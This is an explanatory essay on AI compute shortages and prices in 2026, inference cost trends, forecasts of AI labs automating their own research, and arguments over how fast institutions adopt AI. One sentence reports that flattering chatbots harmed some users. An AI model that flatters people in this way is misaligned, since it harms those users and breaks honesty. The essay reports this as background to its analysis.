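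*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a post on Steve Newman's blog Second Thoughts, describes the effects of a shortage of computing power that spring. AI companies, especially Anthropic, were tightening usage limits or replacing flat fees with usage-based charges. Anthropic's services often failed, and its attempts to free up computing power made its coding agent worse at least three times. Newman blamed the growth of agents, since a single request can keep one working for hours and a software engineer may run many at once. Rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, rose sharply. According to the business school IMD, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer.

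By late November the shortage seemed to be easing. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, the Chinese news agency Cailianshe reported in *SpaceX reportedly cuts Blackwell GPU rents by up to 35%* (2026). Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and the cut brought their price down to what Anthropic and Google paid for large orders. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Shares in AI companies had fallen sharply during the autumn, and Michael Parekh took the rent cuts as an early warning of a glut in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026).

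But rents were falling from a very high peak. An index from the trading platform Ornn put the H200 at $6.53 an hour in late November, 16 percent below its high earlier that month but 43 percent above its price in early September. The newer B200, at $9.07, was 34 percent above its September price. Elon Musk said that SpaceX's average rental price was still rising, because tightly connected clusters had become more expensive while deployments of up to about 5,000 chips had become cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has chips to rent out, so he has reason to say this, but other sellers gave similar accounts. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts at the end of October that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon's cloud division said it was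 sold out into 2028, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

The fall in shares is weak evidence either way. Alphabet lost almost 13 percent of its value in one day at the end of October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Investors were worried about its search business and its spending. The rents suggest that computing power was still scarce in late 2026, but that the shortage had eased over the previous few weeks, most of all for small customers.

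### How long the price would stay high

The most common reply to Ord is that AI of a given ability quickly becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), written in response to his work, estimates that this cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third of o4-mini's.

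*The Price of Progress* (2025), which used a larger set of prices, also found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, but Epoch AI has since cautioned that those figures leave out reasoning models and that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a system that cost $10,000 an hour would take about two to three years to reach $120 an hour, the rate for a human software engineer in one of Ord's comparisons. That would leave some useful time for study, but not very much. The number of copies would probably grow more slowly than the price fell, because prices also fall when sellers compete harder or newer chips do more for the same money, and neither lets existing chips run more copies.

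Some of the savings come from distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger or slower one. DeepMind used a version of this in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible moves to find good ones, and DeepMind then trained it to pick those moves without searching. After many rounds, it played at the level of a human professional without search and far better than any person when it could search. If developers could do the same with language models, they would pay for the extra inference once, during training, and could then run many copies cheaply.

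Ord wrote that this could make AI progress much faster, but noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet shown it working for language models over many rounds. A single round is common, and Epoch AI counts it among the main reasons that prices fall. The resulting models, however, tend to be more brittle and do better on tests than in real use. A model below a certain size also probably cannot be a good general agent, however well the developer trains it.

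An expensive system might also help make itself cheaper. At $10,000 an hour, a developer could run 100 copies for a week for about $170 million. Anthropic was spending more than four times that each week on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the copies found how to halve the computation each needed, the developer could run twice as many on the same chips. One commenter expected a large group of copies to find savings of this kind within a week. Ord argued that costs must eventually reach a floor, and nobody knows whether it would be low enough for most uses.

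The newest abilities can stay expensive even as older ones get cheaper. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Newman quotes, argued that a model equal to Anthropic's Mythos might be very cheap within a year, but that Mythos's successor would cost more than Mythos did. He thought the best abilities had been getting more expensive for years. Newman expected that in a year the tools he was renting for $200 a month would cost $20 a month, but that he would be spending more anyway because he would want the newer ones.

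Ord looked for this pattern in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025. He used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete half the time, where length is how long a person would take. At their most efficient, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 for each hour of human work they replaced. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Ord cautioned that he had data for few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were probably too high, because METR had estimated them from the price of o1.

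A later critic went through METR's records of individual tasks and found that, on tasks near the limit of each model's ability, successful attempts cost only about 3 percent of what a person would have cost. This share had not risen as models improved. A task of one to two hours typically cost $1.29 with GPT-5. Ord's figures were higher mainly because he took the budget a model needed to reach its limit, which has to cover some much longer tasks, and divided it by the length of a task at the limit. The critic's method probably somewhat understates the models' costs, since they may succeed mostly on the easier tasks of a given length. Counting failed attempts raised the cost of several reasoning models, but there was still no upward trend.

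The critic's method is better for judging what a typical task costs, and it suggests that AI agents are still far cheaper than software engineers for the work they can do. Price lists give Leicht's point more support. In May 2026 a million output tokens cost $30 from GPT-5.5, then one of the best models, and $4 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was about as capable as the GPT-5 that OpenAI had released the previous August. Part of the gap is profit, since Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI kept about half of what it charged while Moonshot sold close to cost. Even so, a token from one of the best models would have cost almost four times as much to provide as one from a model at the level OpenAI had reached nine months earlier.

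These prices are not yet a test of Ord's main prediction, because no model has matched people across all kinds of work. In early 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* that he expected rising costs to slow AI progress noticeably only from 2027 onward.

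## The case that the first copies will work on AI research inside one company

Even if a new model costs too much for most customers, the company that made it can use it in its own research. A few hundred thousand copies would add little to a world economy with more than three billion workers, but they would far outnumber the people who develop the leading models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the frontier laboratories together employed around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. A company running 300,000 copies would have 30 for each of those people. On this view, a new model would speed up AI research before it had much effect on the rest of the economy.

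AI research also suits AI workers better than most sciences do. Its experiments run on computers, so a copy can start one without a technician or a laboratory. Biologists rarely publish failed experiments, but Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* added that AI companies have an exact record of every experiment they run, including the failures, and can use it to train models to do research.

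### A forecast for one company's chips

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own research during 2027. Romeo Dean's supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (2025), estimates how many chips such a company would have and how it would use them. The table gives part of his forecast.

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
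|---|---|---|---|
| Average chips in use (H100e) | 1 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The forecast for the number of chips still looks accurate. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2026, as it did in 2025, the company would start 2027 with about 7 million H100e.

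Dean kept the share for running AI researchers at 6 percent because he expected the company to have plenty of AI researchers and too few chips for their experiments. By the end of 2027, experiments would get almost six times as much computing power as the AI researchers planning them. He called these shares a best guess, and they depend on the scenario's very fast progress. The share for customers was too low from the start, since OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers in 2025. A company that needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips may not be able to cut their share as quickly as OpenBrain does.

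### Many copies or fast ones

Dean also calculated how a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. His example uses 1,000 specialized inference chips of a kind he expected by 2027. Together they would match 100,000 H100s in arithmetic and 200,000 in memory bandwidth. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second from it. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each.

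To run as many copies as possible, the company puts a full set of weights on each chip and uses another 11 terabytes of the chip's memory for KV caches. That is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of text each. The chip must read all 16 terabytes of weights and caches to generate one token for every copy, and it can do this 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips can therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

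To run the fastest copies, the company spreads one set of weights over ten chips and uses it for only ten copies. Together the ten chips fetch 7,200 terabytes a second, and each token now takes only 5.3 terabytes. Each copy therefore writes about 1,350 tokens a second, but the 1,000 chips can run only 1,000 copies.

Copies in the second arrangement are 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. That is fewer copies than under Steinhardt's rule, which would leave about 2,700 at that speed. Smaller increases in speed reduce total output much less. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean expected the company to have the equivalent of 4,000 of these chips and to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. Together they would produce 69 million tokens a second, compared with 79 million if the company ran as many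 copies as it could. Dean noted that he had not fully accounted for delays in moving data between chips, which would mostly affect the fastest copies.

Whether many slow copies or a few fast ones get more research done depends on how well the work can be divided. Economists often describe this with an exponent, here called λ:

research speed = speed of each copy × (number of copies)^λ

If λ were 1, doubling the number of copies would help as much as doubling their speed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used 0.7 in his calculations, and Tom Davidson later suggested 0.4. In Dean's example, a λ of 0.7 means the 440,000 slow copies do 2.4 times as much research as the 1,000 fast ones. With a λ of 0.4, the fast copies do 2.6 times as much as the slow ones. At 0.55, which Greenblatt came to prefer, the two are nearly equal. These exponents are guesses,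 and Greenblatt doubted that 0.4 could hold over such a wide range. A λ of 0.4 would mean that 1,000 average researchers achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast.

Dean gives two inconsistent estimates for late 2027. His summary gives about 1 million copies, each writing 500 words a second. His table gives 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens (about 320 words) a second, so their total output is less than 40 percent of the summary's figure. The table is the better guide because it also lists the chips and the size of the model.

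### How research could speed itself up

In the scenario, OpenBrain's best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable, because the copies keep finding better ways to build it. They can make the model more capable, or reduce the compute it needs so that more copies fit on the same chips. Either improvement gives the company more research capacity to find the next one, without waiting for new chips. People who hold this view consider a few hundred thousand AI researchers so important because of this feedback.

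Each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last, so feedback alone does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. Greenblatt proposed asking what would happen if the AI researchers' total output doubled while the number of chips stayed the same. If the rate of algorithmic progress then more than doubled, each doubling would come sooner than the one before, but if it less than doubled, progress would slow down. In early 2025 he put the chance of a "software-only singularity" at roughly 50 percent. He was referring to a scenario in which better software alone brings gains worth more than 500 times as much computing power, beyond the existing trend. Gains of that size equal about five years of normal algorithmic progress.

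He based this on how fast AI research had been growing. Algorithms had improved about 3.5-fold a year. Computing power for research had grown about fourfold a year, and researchers' labor about 1.6-fold after an adjustment for the difficulty of dividing work. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would make progress 2.5 times more slowly, which gives computing power a weight of 0.4 in research and labor a weight of 0.6. A commenter found a mistake in his first calculation, and Greenblatt accepted the corrected version:

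ratio = 0.6 × ln(3.5) ÷ (0.4 × ln(4) + 0.6 × ln(1.6)) ≈ 0.9

The logarithms (ln) turn yearly multiples into growth rates. Dividing the growth rate of algorithms by that of all research inputs gives about 1.5, which means algorithms improved about 1.5 times as fast as the inputs grew. The 0.6 at the front lowers this to 0.9, because labor would be the only input still growing if the number of chips were fixed. Progress accelerates if the result is above 1, so at 0.9 it would gradually slow.

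But the calculation counts each doubling of algorithmic efficiency as only one doubling of the work AI researchers can do. Davidson thought it should count as about two, because better algorithms make a model more capable as well as cheaper to run. That would raise the ratio to 1.8. After their exchange, Greenblatt raised his probability to about 60 percent.

Davidson, who developed his version of the argument with Daniel Eth, asked how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. He called this number r, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Software doubles, in this sense, when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. He started with a value measured for computer vision, then adjusted it for the ways a company's automated research would differ.

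| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers cannot look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

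Only the starting value comes directly from data on researchers and results. The other steps are mostly judgment. The second step matters as much here as it did in Greenblatt's calculation, because without it r would end up well below 1. Davidson's range for the final value of r was 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a chance of just under 60 percent that r is above 1. He also thought that any acceleration in progress might not last long.

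### Copies and experiments need the same chips

Inference Magazine argued in early 2025 that AI companies lack the computing power to test all the ideas they already have. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, had said in a podcast that the Gemini program might go five times faster with ten times as much computing power. He also said that colleagues had long lists of things to try, and that most of the work was figuring out why an idea had failed, not writing code.

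If this is right, it matters a lot that copies and experiments run on the same chips. Inference Magazine guessed that a company uses about 60 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 20 percent to train its next big model and 10 percent for experiments. The company can't run millions of copies on its training cluster without giving up the next model, so copies doing research would probably have to use the 10 percent meant for experiments. Inference Magazine concluded that if the copies' ideas were no better than those of the best human researcher, the company should not run any.

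Douglas' guess also changes Greenblatt's result. If ten times the computing power makes research five times faster, computing power has a weight of about 0.7 and labor only 0.3. Putting these weights into the formula lowers the ratio from 0.9 to about 0.34. Even with Davidson's two doublings, the ratio would be below 0.7 and progress would slow down. Whether research accelerates therefore depends largely on the weight of computing power, and the two available values for it come from one researcher's remark in an interview and another's guess, which was based partly on an informal poll.

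Dean's forecast shows how little computing power a company might have for experiments relative to the amount of thinking its copies do. At the end of 2027, OpenBrain has about 5 million H100e for experiments and 600,000 copies working as AI researchers, or about nine H100e per copy. Dean estimated that OpenAI had close to that amount per employee in 2024. But the copies think more than 30 times as fast as a person, so each person's worth of thinking gets only about a quarter of an H100e.

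The conclusion that a company should run no copies is still too strong, because it assumes that more thought cannot make up at all for fewer experiments. Suppose a company cuts the share of its computing power used for experiments from 10 percent to 4 and runs AI researchers on the 6 percent it frees. With Douglas' weights, progress would fall by nearly half if labor stayed the same, and an eightfold increase in useful labor would make up the loss. Three hundred thousand copies as good as the company's own staff should provide much more than that, even allowing for the difficulty of dividing the work. The company could also take chips from serving customers, as OpenBrain does, and leave the experiments alone.

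With more thought, copies could check code for errors before an experiment runs, or stop one early when the result is clear. They might also learn to predict results well enough to skip many experiments. Greenblatt thought developers could train models for this on the results of tens of thousands of past experiments, far more than any person could study. Inference Magazine listed better predictions among the ways its own argument could be wrong, because they would get around the shortage. But it doubted that anyone could get much better at the biggest decisions, such as which new methods to include in a large training run. A method that helps a small model sometimes harms a large one, and the company may only learn this by trying it at full scale.

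Better algorithms also reduce the computation some experiments need. If a model needs half as much computation to run, an experiment that tests the finished model needs half as much too. The computation needed for experiments that train a new model from scratch probably falls more slowly, so Greenblatt expected a company with a fixed number of chips to do fewer of these experiments, or to do them on smaller models.

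Davidson pointed out that past growth in computing power may have contributed less to AI progress than it seems. The number of chips companies had for research quadrupled each year, but their best models grew about as fast, so they could run no more experiments near full size than before. If those are the experiments that matter, better ideas must explain more of the past progress, and automated researchers could achieve more on a fixed number of chips.

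### Evidence from 2026

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence, most of it from Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share also does not measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

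METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much Anthropic's AI research had sped up. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

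The estimate comes mainly from benchmark scores, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders also cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

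Dean forecast that AI would make research four times as fast in the first quarter of 2027. METR's estimate for October 2026 was half that, but the two figures are not quite comparable. Dean appears to have compared research with and without AI, while METR compared Anthropic with its recent past, when its researchers already had some help from AI.

These results also bear on how much labor matters compared with experiments. Anthropic had estimated earlier in the year that its Mythos model made employees about four times as productive, and that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed both figures and guessed that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Algorithmic progress alone would double if labor were about 3 times as fast under Greenblatt's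 weights, or 10 times as fast under Douglas'.

If METR is right that progress has already about doubled, mostly because of AI, then 40 is almost certainly too high, because it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers were working 40 times as fast by October. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments cancels most of the benefit of extra labor. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic was also adding computing power quickly in 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but more chips for experiments could still have contributed.

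AI has made the most progress in the parts of research that have a clear answer. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared how Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This skill, which Inference Magazine considered hardest to automate, is improving fast, although choosing one step well is easier than planning a whole line of research.

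Models have done worse at inventing important new methods. In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, they failed to find a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration at Anthropic so far therefore seems to come from people giving AI more and more of their work. As long as people still provide the main ideas and choose among them, ten times as many copies would not get ten times as much research done.

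This could change quickly, and people outside the company might not notice at first. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

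## The case that institutions, not chips, will set the pace

Faster research inside an AI company does not by itself change how a hospital, a court or a factory works. Some writers therefore think the number of copies has little effect on how fast society changes. Companies, customers and lawmakers take years to adjust to a new technology, and some physical processes cannot be sped up by more thinking. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, made the best-known case for this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

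Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare it to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their claim that a long chain of causes connects a better model to its effects on society. Benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, so the effects can be slow even when progress in the laboratory is fast.

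The July talk *What will be left for us to work on* (Narayanan, 2026) described four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products around them, and early users learn to work with those products. Finally, organizations, industries and laws change so that people can make full use of them. Narayanan expected this last stage to take decades and thought it had not really started, even in software engineering.

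A developer with plenty of chips can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. But use of reasoning rose sharply once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched reasoning on and off automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything.

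### Deciding to use AI

Many people use AI, but only for a small share of their work. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, for a World Bank conference, report that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Assuming that AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, he estimated that it raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

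OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026) compared how much workers use AI with how much they could. It sorted more than 900 occupations, covering nearly all American employment, by how AI might affect them. It put 18 percent of jobs in the group with the highest short-term risk of automation, which includes data entry, bookkeeping and customer service. According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*, AI could in theory do 90 percent of the tasks in these occupations, but workers used it for less than a quarter of those tasks, or at most about 22 percent of the total.

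The estimate of possible use is a judgment about what models can do, not the result of trying them in each job. OpenAI's data on actual use probably also miss work that people do with other companies' models. But that March, two Anthropic researchers also found that actual use covered only a fraction of what was feasible (Massenkoff and McCrory 2026, *Labor market impacts of AI*). Companies that sell AI may want to play down job losses, but they have little reason to understate how much people use their products.

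Some of this gap may reflect the models' weaknesses rather than people's slowness. Narayanan suggested that people who try AI at work and give up may know something its developers do not. These users most often cite reliability as their concern. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, and a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, so someone would have to check all its work. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

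A more reliable model might remove this obstacle, though running more copies of an unreliable one would not. Part of the delay in adopting AI could therefore disappear after a jump in capability, even if institutions moved no faster.

### Reorganizing the work

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Older factories had one large steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which did not work well. The large gains came when they arranged the factory around an assembly line, which they could do because electricity can power a machine wherever it is needed. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and the whole process took about 40 years.

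In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They argue that AI has greatly shortened the building but not the other two parts. People must still work out what customers need and understand the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan guessed that writing and debugging code had only ever been about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a project would go 1.5 times as fast, however many copies of the model the company ran.

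Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this idea with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

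| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The study was not a randomized experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to do more work anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI. Such timing also would not easily explain why the effect shrinks so steadily from code to releases.

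The researchers explained the pattern with a model in which each stage combines AI's output from the stage before with human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. If both count equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

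output = (0.5 × AI⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged, ten times as much code would raise the output of the next stage by 26 percent, and so would a thousand times as much. If this formula held, almost all the copies a developer could add would be useless for that stage.

But human effort may not remain necessary at every stage. Tools that complete lines of code raised releases by 10 percent, and the agents that followed brought the total increase to 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues thought further gains would depend on whether new tools write code that needs less review or take over more of the later work. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that people will keep the first and last parts of the work. They give legal liability as one reason, but their forecast is partly a recommendation, because they also want society to keep people accountable.

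More releases do not always lead to more use, either. Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. AI could help most there, because companies do not have to find customers for that software.

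### Steps that more thought cannot speed up

Testing a new drug can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Suppose researchers need five years to find a promising drug and ten to test it. If a million copies found the drug in a day, patients would still wait ten years. The copies could also choose drugs that are more likely to pass, so that more trials succeed, though each would take just as long.

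Narayanan also pointed to weather forecasting. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time, so no forecaster, however intelligent, could precisely predict the weather on a given day next year. He and Kapoor think that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits and that people are already close to them. That claim is much more speculative than the one about drug trials, because few tasks have a limit that anyone can calculate.

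Laws can cause delays as long as a drug trial, but governments can change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernizing it. A government that believed it was losing a race might act faster. It could take only weeks to pass a law letting AI make certain decisions, but it could not shorten a ten-year study of a drug's side effects to one year.

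### Signs in the productivity figures

If AI were already changing most work, national statistics should show workers producing more per hour. The economist Jason Furman (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, that he believed AI was starting to raise productivity a little, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". This was his reading of the data, separate from the article's main calculation, which covered spending on data centers and the rise in AI companies' shares.

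Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that American labor productivity had grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, or about 14 percent in all, and that AI might account for half a percentage point of that total. He thought most companies had not yet used AI on a large scale. Some had become less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10 percent had learned to use it well and gained a lot. Economists call this pattern, in which productivity falls before it rises, a J-curve.

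Furman expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After ten years, workers would produce 28 percent more per hour at 2.5 percent growth and 159 percent more at 10 percent. He was still optimistic, because companies could gain a great deal from existing models even if the models never improved.

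Other economists disagree about whether the rise has begun. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on productivity small so far and attributed the recent pickup mainly to older causes. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that a Stanford expert took the opposite view in February. All of them were looking at the use of existing models, so the figures cannot rule out that productivity would respond faster to a much better model.

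### Effects that need little reorganization

People who expect faster change often have in mind a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could take over the job of an employee who works from home. Companies already know how to give such employees accounts and access to files, send them tasks and check the results. If an AI system could work the same way, companies would need to reorganize little to use it, and it could do some of that work itself, such as connecting old software to new. The comparison with electricity is weak here because an electric motor could not help redesign the factory.

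Narayanan has replied that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement for the steam engine. An AI worker would still need knowledge that a company's staff have never written down, and some laws would bar it from certain jobs. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 he still thought general-purpose agents were too unreliable to work unsupervised where mistakes have serious consequences.

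New companies could avoid much of the reorganization by building themselves around AI from the start. The Federal Reserve paper found that companies producing AI models had grown fast enough to account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Other industries might take longer. A new company that started with 0.1 percent of a market and tripled its share every year would need between five and six years to reach 50 percent. It would also have to win customers' trust and get any licenses it needed. Narayanan and Kapoor considered a version of this idea in which investors buy dental practices or accounting firms and rebuild them around AI, and thought it was too early to tell whether it would work.

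Neither drop-in workers nor new companies have yet changed the economy on a large scale, so the case for them is still mostly a forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects much faster change. In *Import AI 458* (2026), he predicted changes larger than anyone alive has experienced and thought the technology behind them could arrive within two years.

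The evidence on software releases, use at work and productivity covers AI's effects on ordinary work, mostly in existing organizations. It has little bearing on effects that a few people could cause. A company can use its own model for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and METR's study of Anthropic provides some direct evidence of that. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

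Persuasion needs many listeners, but hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, so a developer could give them all a more persuasive model on the day it finished testing. AI companions became popular, and flattering chatbots harmed some users, without any company or government having to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that both developments surprised most observers.

A criminal group could likewise use a few thousand copies to search for weaknesses in other people's computers, whether or not those people use AI. Slow institutions would increase the danger, because a hospital that needs years to replace its old software also needs years to secure it. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society resilient enough to withstand attacks whoever has the technology. They oppose relying on restricted access to powerful models because they think the shock would be more sudden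 if the restrictions failed. But many of the improvements they want would have to come from the organizations they expect to change slowly.

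## How many workers' output the existing chips could produce

If organizations take years to adopt a new model, its copies could do far more work than they are given. How much they could do depends on how many tokens the chips can generate and how many tokens it takes to do a person's daily work. Researchers often express this capacity in worker equivalents, where one worker equivalent is the model output that matches one person's working day on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI made an estimate of this kind for OpenAI in October 2025, and in May 2026 it published a detailed calculation of how many tokens the world's chips could generate. Combining the two gives between 5 million and 7 billion worker equivalents for the same chips.

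### How many tokens the chips could write

For the May calculation, Epoch AI assumed that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, the open model with a trillion weights. There were about 3.4 million of these chips, enough for 48,000 racks of 72, and they provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

Each request in the calculation produces 1,000 tokens of output from 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input. The shortest request is slightly longer than the average on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. An average request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of input, and a long coding session can easily exceed 128,000.

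Chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI assumed that each stage takes as long as the slower of the two. The table gives the times for one GB200 rack that handles B short requests together.

| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Moving data (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens per request | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing 1,000 tokens per request | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

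Memory bandwidth limits how fast the chips can generate output, while arithmetic speed limits how fast they can process input. Generating 1,000 tokens requires fetching the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds regardless of how many requests the chips process together. Each request adds about half a millisecond for its own KV cache.

Since writing leaves much of the arithmetic capacity idle, an operator can use it to read the next batch of requests. The time for a whole batch is then:

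time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

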